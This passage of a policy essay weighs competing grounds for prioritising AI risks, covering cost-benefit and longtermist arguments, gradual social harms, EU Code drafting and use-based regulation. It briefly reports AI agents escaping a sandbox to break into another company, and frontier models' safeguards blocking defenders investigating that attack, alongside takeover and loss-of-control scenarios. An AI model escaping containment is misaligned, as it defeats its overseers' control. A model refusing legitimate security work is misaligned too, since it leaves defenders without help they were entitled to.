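The package therefore passes. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive, so even if nobody born later counts, the benefits are worth $517 billion and the package still passes. The argument relies only on the estimates of risk and cost and the premise that the deaths of living people matter. It doesn't require longtermism, the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well.

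The weakest of those estimates is the 0.1-point cut. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and their best guess is 0.5 points. On the cautious assumptions, the package would fail if the true cut were below about 0.06 points, so the 0.1-point estimate leaves little room for error. With the US Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, a cut of only about 0.025 points would be enough.

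The package is also mostly about pandemics. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of an itemised total of about $320 billion, and the calculation leaves out the cost of restricting a model. A regulator who wants to use the method must also count the medicines, software and other benefits that people lose when a model arrives late or refuses their requests. On the cautious figures, cutting the risk of global catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points is worth about $65 billion to Americans. A rule that achieved this would pass if it cost them less than that over the decade, including the value of any major medical advance it delayed.

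Sceptics can fairly object that nobody knows the chance of an event that has never happened, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative. For pandemics, they can also argue from experience. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. No similar argument from experience exists for loss of control. On this argument, the case for acting on biological risks is therefore firmer than the case for acting on AI takeover, even though Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is higher.

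### The longtermist argument

Longtermists put the number of lives at stake much higher because they also count future generations. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that total utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, implies that we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue from a broader set of moral views that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future.

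Their first premise is that an enormous number of beings may live in the future. They think any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10^24, partly because humanity might spread through the galaxy or create conscious digital minds. For readers who find this too speculative, they also use 10^14, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years.

The second premise is a response to the objection that the effects of our actions fade. Some conditions last for an extremely long time once they begin. Extinction is the clearest case. Another is a world permanently controlled by a superintelligent AI, whether the AI seized power itself or an authoritarian ruler built it to enforce his ideology. If we can change the odds of entering such a condition, our actions will have lasting effects.

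The third premise is that we can change those odds. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. If there would otherwise be 10^24 future beings, each $100 would do as much good on average as saving a trillion lives, or 100 lives if there would be 10^14. The same $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives in the near future.

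Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify policies that a democratic government could not sustain. If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice by the living is justified for a tiny reduction in the risk. A government that followed the argument might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would remove it. Shulman and Thornley add that extra spending soon achieves less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys humanity's future, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance reduces the overall risk by half a percentage point. Wastewater monitoring that halves the second chance would do the same on its own, but would remove only a quarter of a point if research were already safer. They therefore expect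 policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to provide most of the protection that longtermists want, which gives longtermists a practical reason to argue for such policies in politics.

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad disputes the size of the stakes. He argues that people who think humanity faces high existential risk should usually place a lower value on reducing it, because saving humanity today is worth less if something else will probably destroy it soon. In a simple model with a one-in-five risk of extinction every century, humanity lasts about five centuries on average, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds five years to that average. With a one-in-100 risk, humanity lasts about 100 centuries on average, and the same cut adds a century.

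If each century has ten billion lives and a one-in-five risk of existential catastrophe, the expected future holds 50 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill's $100 of AI safety work would then be equivalent to saving 0.05 lives. That is still twice as good as spending the money on bednets, but on their main estimate it was 40 trillion times as good. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad identifies three errors in such calculations and finds that correcting them also puts the value of reducing risk far below leading estimates.

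Longtermists could reply that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, a claim known as the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad considers it poorly supported. An online reply to him, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, questions whether the risk is so high. An annual extinction risk of 0.1% implies about 1,000 more years on average, while a risk of 0.01% implies 10,000. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, more than five times the pessimistic figure. The same averaging helps longtermists who rely on the time of perils hypothesis, since even a 1% chance that it is true and leads to 10^24 lives adds 10^22 to the expected total. Thorstad's criticism therefore does not refute longtermism, but it makes the argument depend heavily on unlikely scenarios with huge stakes.

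Many people distrust that kind of reasoning. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the worry with a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves 1,000 times as many lives on average, but someone who takes it will almost certainly save no one. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

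They have two replies. The first comes from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who imagine a series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before but a far bigger prize. Someone who always prefers the next gamble will end up choosing a tiny chance of an enormous prize over the gamble they started with, which seems absurd. But to stop at some point in the series, they must hold that no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a minute drop in the odds, which also seems absurd. The second reply is that the probabilities are not so tiny when a whole society acts. They estimate that a government that spends $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. People take precautions against much smaller risks, such as the one-in-a-million risk of death from cycling 35 miles.

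The second reply works for the chance of averting a catastrophe. It works less well for how much is at stake, because the main estimate depends on unlikely events such as settling the galaxy. The estimate of 10^14 avoids that problem, and AI safety still does well on it. But that result assumes that $1 billion has a 1% effect, and Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard quantitative evidence for this. The objection is much weaker against the argument from people now alive, because governments routinely regulate risks such as a 1% chance of death in a decade.

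### A duty to avoid irreversible loss

Some people would put extinction and permanent loss of control first without multiplying probabilities by harms. Nobody would be able to correct the mistake afterward, whereas the survivors of most other disasters can rebuild and change the law. The living also inherited their institutions and knowledge from earlier generations, and arguably hold them in trust. A trustee may take ordinary risks with the money in her care, but she may not bet all of it on a coin toss that pays slightly better than even odds, even though the bet has a positive expected value. In the same way, a company or government would do wrong by gambling with everyone's future, even if the expected benefits were greater than the expected losses.

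This argument requires no estimate of how many people will ever live, and it fits Bengio and colleagues' warning that people may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Under it, unlike under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the last survivors' loss of any chance to recover is a wrong in addition to the deaths.

Taken literally, however, the duty would forbid nearly everything, because almost any new technology has some minute chance of leading to disaster. It could also count against delaying a model, because the delay might leave humanity without the vaccine it needs in a later pandemic. Supporters can answer that the duty applies only to a credible danger above some level of probability, and that whoever creates the danger must show that it is below that level. This is sensible, but it makes the duty depend on estimates of probability again. The duty would still be distinctive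 in that no amount of profit or convenience could justify a risk above the limit.

### Who bears the harm

All these arguments can obscure who would suffer. Shulman and Thornley assume that every person faces the same risk of dying in a catastrophe. In a real pandemic or famine, a family with savings and a good hospital nearby would be more likely to survive. Their main calculation also counts only American lives, about 4% of humanity, and values them by what Americans would pay for safety. Because people with less money can pay less, a poor country that copied the method might value its citizens' lives at a fraction of the American figure.

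Shulman and Thornley see part of this problem. They say that foreign lives matter morally and note that the Biden administration counted harm to foreigners when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions. They would also count what citizens are willing to pay for moral causes that don't benefit them. Counting these things would raise the total value of preventing catastrophe, but it wouldn't necessarily direct help to those most at risk, because a government could meet the target by protecting the people who are cheapest to protect.

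In a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism conflicts with moral views that limit how far small claims can add up across people. On such views, a child who will die of malaria without a bednet has a strong claim to help, and the claims of a vast number of people who would each gain a tiny chance of a benefit may not outweigh it.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that refusing to add up small claims would excuse people from too many duties. One person's vote, or one British volunteer in the Second World War, makes only a tiny expected difference to any other individual, yet people may still have a duty to vote or fight. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. This concession seems important, because choosing the far future over bednets does involve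 giving up such a chance.

One objection to appealing to future generations is that our choices affect who will be born, so future people may have no complaint against us. A reply is that climate policy also changes who is born, and governments still have a duty to limit warming. But a warmer world will contain people who suffer from the heat, whereas extinction would leave no later people to suffer. Someone can therefore think that climate change wrongs future generations and still doubt that never existing wrongs anybody. The argument from people now alive avoids this dispute, because they already exist and would lose their lives.

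### How the lists differ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator can halve one of two risks at the same cost. The first is a 10% chance, over a decade, of an AI-assisted chemical or cyberattack that would kill 100,000 people in one region. The second is a one-in-a-million chance of losing control of an AI system that then kills all eight billion people. The expected death toll is 10,000 from the first risk and 8,000 from the second, so a cost-benefit analysis that counts only people alive now slightly favors reducing the risk of the regional attack.

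A longtermist would put loss of control first. Even with only 10^14 future lives at stake, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives, while humanity would recover from the regional attack. Someone who wants above all to avoid irreversible loss would probably agree, if they considered that chance a credible danger. But they might also prioritize a regional attack that could wipe out a small people and its language, even if it killed no more people than other regional attacks.

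The lists differ less if loss of control is more likely. Ord's estimate of 10% per century is roughly 1% per decade, which at five billion deaths means 50 million deaths per decade on average. At that probability, loss of control ranks far above the regional attack on all three arguments. The choice of ethical theory therefore matters most to people who think loss of control is very unlikely.

The priority given to pandemics and nuclear war also depends on how much weight the long-term future gets. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that $100 spent on AI safety does 5,000 times as much good as $100 spent on strengthening health systems against pandemics. This comparison is rough, because the pandemic figure assumes a broad and expensive programme and the AI figure is largely a judgement. On their lowest estimate of the size of the future, the pandemic spending does slightly less good than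 bednets. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about 50 times as likely as one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Cost-benefit analysis therefore gives more weight than longtermism does to keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, which Shulman and Thornley recommend. Longtermists still have some reason to worry about nuclear war, since it would leave humanity more vulnerable to other disasters.

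The biggest difference concerns surveillance. One of Greaves and MacAskill's main fears is that an authoritarian state will get superintelligent AI first and use an AI police force to prevent any rebellion forever. A longtermist who shares that fear, or anyone who prioritizes avoiding irreversible loss, should put surveillance and automated policing near the top of the list. A calculation that counts only deaths would give these capabilities no weight, because such a regime might last for thousands of years without a massacre.

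## The case for putting rights and gradual social harms first

Counting deaths also misses harms other than surveillance. A recruitment model can reject people because of their race, and a few companies can come to control much of an economy, without anyone dying in an incident that a regulator could investigate. People who would put such harms first have two main arguments. One is that violating a person's rights is a wrong that benefits to other people do not cancel. The other is that slow social damage can itself end in catastrophe, so even someone who cares only about catastrophe should watch for it.

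### Rights as limits on trade-offs

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a large enough gain outweighs any loss. Suppose a recruitment model saves employers €50 million a year in staff time, but marks down applicants with foreign names, so that 1,000 qualified people each miss a job worth €20,000 to them. The losses come to €20 million, so the analysis favours using the model. The employers could pay each of these applicants €20,000 and keep €30 million of the savings. Most people would still think the employers had wronged the applicants, regardless of how much they saved.

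Robert Nozick called rights "side constraints", limits on how anyone may pursue a goal, however good. Ronald Dworkin called them "trumps" that an individual holds against appeals to the general welfare. On either account, the applicants have a claim to equal treatment, and other people's savings do not count against it.

Few legal rights are absolute, though. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows many rights to be limited if the limits are set by law, necessary, proportionate, and leave the essence of the right intact. That is why police may tap a suspect's phone with a warrant. The more plausible version of the argument is therefore that violating a right is sometimes justified to protect other people's rights, but never for profit or convenience.

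Treating rights as side constraints makes prioritising harder, because the victims of a biological attack have rights too, including the right to life. Side constraints limit what each of us may do, but they offer much less guidance on which of other people's violations to prevent first. A regulator who counts violations to decide will soon be comparing numbers again.

Under this argument, a regulator still could not ignore discrimination just because the models responsible are good for growth. What a government does also counts differently from what it fails to prevent. A police force that uses a model to track every protester is violating rights itself, whereas an agency that tests too slowly to stop a cyberattack has failed to prevent someone else's crime. Rights therefore give strong grounds for restricting the state's own use of AI, but weaker grounds for ranking a biased hiring tool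 above a biological weapon.

### How slow harms could become catastrophic

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to the collapse of civilisation. On the "decisive" route, one extremely capable system causes an abrupt disaster, such as a takeover. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include manipulation, surveillance, lost privacy and lost jobs, which people usually class as ethical issues.

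She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens, and watch them more closely when they resist. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people distrust what officials tell them, and riots spread. Governments preoccupied with their own crises fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

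A simple calculation shows why resilience matters. Suppose a severe shock arrives once a decade and society has a 1% chance of failing to recover from each one. The chance of collapse over a century is then about 10%. If weaker courts, newspapers and public trust raise the chance of failure to 5%, the risk over a century rises to about 40%, even though the shocks are no bigger or more frequent. None of the damage to courts or newspapers would have met California's harm threshold.

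Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks now spread widely, but not that the damage is permanent, and most economies recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. She answers that complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with warning signs for each sector. She accepts that researchers still have to test the hypothesis with simulations.

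Kasirzadeh's scenario also gives some support to the lists it is meant to correct. The trigger is a cyberattack, which nearly every current list covers, and preventing it would have prevented this particular collapse. She could fairly respond that a society in that condition would eventually meet another trigger, perhaps an earthquake or a bank failure that no AI regulator could stop.

Power may become catastrophically concentrated without any single triggering event. A few companies could take over most of the work in an economy, use the profits to influence legislators, and become so useful to the government that it cannot risk confronting them. Workers who are easy to replace have little to bargain with, and citizens under surveillance may be afraid to protest. Each step might be legal and even popular. By the time people wanted to reverse the process, they might have lost the means to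 do so.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more modest claim that the harms of existing AI systems can magnify other existential risks. For example, a public that has stopped trusting its health officials will handle an engineered pandemic badly. This claim is easier to accept than a complete path from biased software to the end of civilisation. But neither paper estimates how likely its mechanisms are. That is no reason to dismiss gradual harms, since estimates of AI takeover are also highly speculative, but it does make gradual harms hard to rank against other risks.

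### The drafting of the EU Code

When the EU wrote its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, regulators had to decide where to list harms to rights and gradual social harms. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and campaign groups commented. Over eight months, discrimination moved from the main list of risks to an optional one, and ended up with a status between the two.

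The first draft of the code appeared in November 2024. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it named six types of systemic risk: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Although the list included discrimination, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, complained that the draft paid too little attention to proven risks to fundamental rights and favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". In its consultation survey, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office asked which risks to add to the main list and how to treat AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It allowed 500 characters for each of these answers, compared with 2,000 for questions about transparency and copyright.

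The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sorted risks into two tiers. Companies would have to treat five "selected" risks as systemic: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of human oversight (which now included automated research) and large-scale illegal discrimination. For each risk it identified, a company would also have to define a level it considered unacceptable. The lower tier, "additional risks for consideration", included surveillance, privacy infringements and sexual images made without consent.

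The drafters also published the considerations behind their selection. They asked whether harm could arrive quickly, cascade through society or be impossible to reverse, whether a few people could cause a great deal of it, and whether a model's developer could assess the risk. These questions don't exclude gradual harms, since the drafters explicitly included cascading ones. But the questions about speed and small groups favour selecting weapons and cyberattacks over harms such as an employer slowly shutting people out of work.

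The entry on discrimination covered only illegal discrimination that results from a model's own tendencies, and excluded intentional misuse. It would not have covered a recruiter who used an unbiased model to find and reject pregnant applicants.

In the third draft, published in March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination to the lower tier and made that tier optional. The mandatory list then had the four entries it still has. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) describes an optional list that included risks to free expression, privacy, democratic processes, the environment and financial stability, along with sexual images of children. Companies had to define unacceptable levels of risk only for the mandatory four.

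*Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter to the European Commission from civil society groups including the children's charity 5Rights, first objected on practical grounds that outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had itself identified. A company that never selected discrimination would therefore avoid independent scrutiny of it, and could tell firms building on its model that it had no information about it to share. The letter also objected on moral grounds that the draft would turn the protection of rights and children into "discretionary business decisions". Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues added that these harms are already happening. The letter's signatories suspected that the chairs were under heavy pressure to shorten the Code so that more companies would sign.

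The drafters' stated reason for making these risks optional was that, although serious, they were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as data-protection law and the rules for AI systems used in recruitment or credit scoring. On this view, the harm arises when a particular bank or employer uses the model for a particular purpose.

The final text of July 2025 was a compromise. Companies must list the possible systemic risks from their model, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that they have to consider risks to fundamental rights and societal well-being. A company must now look for discrimination, but it can still conclude that what it found was not systemic, which it cannot do for the four named risks.

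### What the AI Act requires

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

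The drafters' strongest argument rests on the first condition. Fundamental rights appear only in the second, so a threat to them is not enough for a risk to qualify. Discrimination also fits the first condition awkwardly, because it is usually a tendency of a model rather than an ability, and much older and weaker software discriminated too.

Legislators who had negotiated the Act disagreed. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the responsible commissioner, they argued that a model can count as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or because of its impact and reach, and that its developer must then assess any systemic risks without further narrowing. Article 51 gives them some support, because it lets the Commission designate a model whose impact is equivalent to that of the most capable ones. If every systemic risk had to come from frontier capabilities,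 a company whose model was designated for its reach alone might have nothing to assess, which would make the designation pointless. However, Article 51 only determines which models the rules cover. The negotiators may have intended the rules to cover the broader set of risks, but they did not write this clearly into the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

Much then depends on how closely a risk must be tied to advanced capabilities. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects to a strict reading of this requirement, but also argues that some discrimination would satisfy it. It cites research finding that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English even though they understand the dialect better. If that holds for newer models, at least one form of discrimination grows with capability, and testers could not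 dismiss it as a problem left over from weaker systems.

The downstream argument is much weaker as a reading of the Act. The third condition concerns risks that spread along the value chain, so the legislators clearly expected some of the harm to occur in products that other firms build. The mandatory risks also cause harm downstream, where a terrorist releases the pathogen or a political operative runs the manipulation campaign. Other laws cover those acts too, but nobody proposed making assessment of biological weapons risk optional for that reason.

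CDT also found gaps in the other laws. A product built on a powerful model may not count as high-risk under the AI Act, and then the duties for high-risk systems do not apply. Where they do apply, the product's maker has to deal only with risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by giving users technical information, and it may be unable to reduce bias that comes from the underlying model in either way. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks to rights applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act contains no such duty.

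The drafters' position still makes some practical sense. OpenAI cannot know how a bank in Lisbon will combine its model with income data and a credit limit, and the bank can test the finished product on its own customers. But the developer can check whether its model rates the same CV differently under different names, and one check can serve every firm that uses the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares this to setting safety standards for a car engine instead of separately certifying every vehicle that contains it. So the drafters had a reasonable legal case for not treating all discrimination as systemic risk but a poor one for letting companies skip the question, and the final text roughly reflects both points.

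### When the danger comes from the state

Most current lists of dangerous capabilities are meant to guard against a novice with a grudge, a criminal gang, or a model that escapes human control. In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) raised the possibility that the dangerous user could be the government.

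The department used Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks, and it wanted the company to allow any lawful use of them. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The department replied that it had no interest in either, but that a supplier could not dictate the terms of lawful military operations. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The department moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with foreign adversaries, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

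Anthropic had different reasons for restricting mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can now assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. This objection is based on rights, and more accurate models would strengthen it. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that current models are too unreliable, so better models might remove that objection.

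Neither use depends on an ability named in the lists of dangerous capabilities. A model that reads purchase histories and location records and summarizes them is doing ordinary office work. Uplift studies would miss the danger too, since they commonly test whether a model helps a novice do what only experts could do before. An intelligence agency already has experts, and the model lets it work at a larger scale. Vetting customers, a safeguard that a developer might use to keep terrorists out, wouldn't help either, because a government department would pass more easily than anybody.

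The law does little to fill this gap. SB 53 exempts lawful federal activity, and the EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The only restrictions at issue in this dispute were in a company's terms of use, and the company could have dropped them under pressure. The department's complaint has some force, because voters did not choose Anthropic to decide how the country defends itself. But that is a reason for legislators to set the limits, and it does not permit a government to do whatever the law does not yet cover.

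### Whether attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms

Many people who work on AI's present harms believe that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recounts in a critical reply. The claim about distraction is partly about psychology and partly about institutions, and the evidence for each differs.

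The best evidence on the psychology comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in subject, not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

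The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. But they did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In every group in the third study, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and about as serious if they happened.

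In the second study, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference just missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). It did not recur in the third study, which was larger. The difference there was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily be chance. The second study's result is therefore probably noise, although a small effect remains possible.

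The experiments have limits that matter for a regulator. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from following years of news coverage. They could also rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas an agency that hires a virologist may have no money left for a specialist in discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social harms less visible.

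Institutions have moved away from some present harms. In 2025 Britain's AI institute stopped focusing on bias, and the Code's drafters took discrimination off the mandatory list. But it is much less clear that fear of extinction caused this. The British institute dropped bias, which had become politically awkward, but kept fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms. At a workshop on the Code, one participant attributed the changes to the need to reduce requirements on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation, a reason that someone worried about human extinction would be unlikely to give.

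*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds similar weaknesses in the broader argument. One version is that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, which then distract from real harms. The paper suggests that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and questions whether hype must lead companies to neglect present harms, since such harms can damage their brands. Talk of existential risk may still crowd out work on present harms, but critics have to show what a particular agency or funder would otherwise have done. So far they have mostly pointed to attention to existential risk and neglect of present harms occurring at the same time.

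*Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and about the connections between them. This seems the right reply to the editorial, and Kasirzadeh's hypothesis strengthens it: if present harms weaken society's ability to survive a shock, reducing them also reduces the risk of catastrophe. Some measures, such as independent assessors, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, serve both purposes directly because they can expose a discriminatory model as well as a dangerous one.

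Testing is harder to share, because a biologist who measures how much a model helps with pathogens cannot easily audit recruitment software too. Kasirzadeh would divide the work between institutions, with central oversight of the most advanced models and a network of sector-specific bodies that share their findings. A data-protection authority or an equality regulator would then use its existing staff to examine gradual harms, without competing for the few people who can test models for biological-weapons risks. The two kinds of testing would still compete for public money and legislators' time.

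## The case for regulating uses rather than capabilities

Data-protection authorities and equality regulators mostly look at what an employer or a bank did with its software, and to whom. They care little about how capable the software was. Some people think AI law in general should likewise govern what people do with a model rather than what it can do, because dangerous capabilities are often dual-use.

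### Where the safeguards belong

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a well-known version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform economies. They argue that a new capability does little good or harm until somebody builds a product around it and organisations change how they work. Since they think benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, they want regulators to focus on it, with exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers.

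Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument about misuse is that a model usually lacks the information to recognise it. A fraudster who targets a company's staff has to find employees who post personal details online, send each one a convincing message, and exploit the accounts of those who fall for it. A model that writes one of the messages receives only a request for a persuasive email. Marketing departments make the same request every day, so the developer can't block the fraudster without blocking them too. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences downstream of the model, at the points an attack has to pass through. For phishing, that means email filters, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, it means screening people who try to buy the materials.

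The argument for regulating uses is strong for persuasive emails, because almost everyone who asks for one is harmless. It is weaker for requests for help making a virus spread more easily. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for that, and a developer could refuse by default and give verified researchers separate access.

Refusals can still hurt legitimate users. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey 2026) recounts that the models' safeguards blocked them, because investigating an attack means showing a model real attack code. The staff turned to an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Chinese company. Vetting defenders in advance might have avoided the problem, but Narayanan and Kapoor predict this kind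 of failure.

They use the term "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as requiring licences to build models or banning the release of open-weight ones. They object partly because criminals can ignore a licensing rule and the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread. They also think such policies create new dangers. If most products rely on a few approved models, a flaw in one model exposes every product that uses it, much as worms once spread through computers running Windows. Their follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, estimates that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. Educated Guesswork's *AI Security Policy* likewise concludes that guardrails cannot stop sophisticated users, who can switch to open models.

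A few months can matter if defenders use them to patch their systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could help in this way. But they mainly favor resilience, which means preparing society so that attacks succeed less often and do less damage. Governments would pay for security testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, reward people who report flaws, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

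Much of this is public spending rather than regulation of how people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government's record on it has been "underwhelming", which they blame on a slow and obstructed policy process. This seems to be the biggest practical weakness in their position. For example, DNA screening is a good reason to worry less about a model's biological knowledge only if suppliers actually do it.

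Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than AI takeover, because these harms arise from people and organisations using AI in their own interests. Kasirzadeh has a similar concern about accumulating harms, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such harms would threaten humanity's existence. A review of their essay in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that its argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, so a legislator could accept the whole essay and still support many AI laws.

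### Frazier's test of a qualitative leap

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, is less opposed to capability rules but would reserve them for a few cases. In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that legislators should concentrate on capabilities that let malicious people do something previously impossible, or possible only for a few well-resourced groups. He thinks existing law can handle most other AI harms with modest changes. He considers deepfakes, for instance, the same kind of problem as older forgeries, although they are more convincing and easier to make. OpenAI's "net new" test is broader in one respect, because it also counts harms that are new only in scale or cost.

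Biological weapons are Frazier's clearest case of a danger that passes the test, which asks who had the ability before, what AI changes, and whether existing law can cope. Before AI, Frazier says, only advanced state programmes could make such weapons. He thinks AI could let people without much scientific training develop deadlier or more transmissible pathogens, which would extend the ability to a new and much larger group. Existing law could not cope with this, because a government can watch a few states for suspicious purchases but cannot watch everyone, and prosecution after an attack comes too late. Frazier would have Congress require supervised access to systems that can optimise genetic sequences or predict how proteins fold.

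The dual-use objection applies even here. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) describes progress on protein folding as one of AI's most promising contributions to medicine, so Frazier's rule would slow some of the research that people most want. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already online. That claim looks weaker now that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, though this does not demonstrate that the risk is high.

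Privacy is a harder case. Under traditional privacy law, an organisation asks for consent before it collects certain data, and people can keep the rest to themselves. Frazier argues that AI breaks this arrangement because it can infer what people never disclosed, such as depression from the way they write or pregnancy from what they buy. Companies can also combine scattered records, and Amodei warned that government agencies could do the same. People can't meaningfully consent to disclosing a fact they don't yet know about themselves. Frazier therefore calls this a genuine leap but accepts that reasonable people might see it as an old problem made worse.

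There is some evidence that predicting people's behaviour is not a new capability. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 applications that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, and found that most use decades-old statistical techniques. If a simple regression can already predict who will fall ill, AI has improved an existing practice. Two regulators who agree about the technology and apply the same test could still reach opposite answers, because their countries' laws differ. A privacy law that covers only the collection of personal information would not cover inferences at all, while one that also governs how organisations use that information might need only a small amendment.

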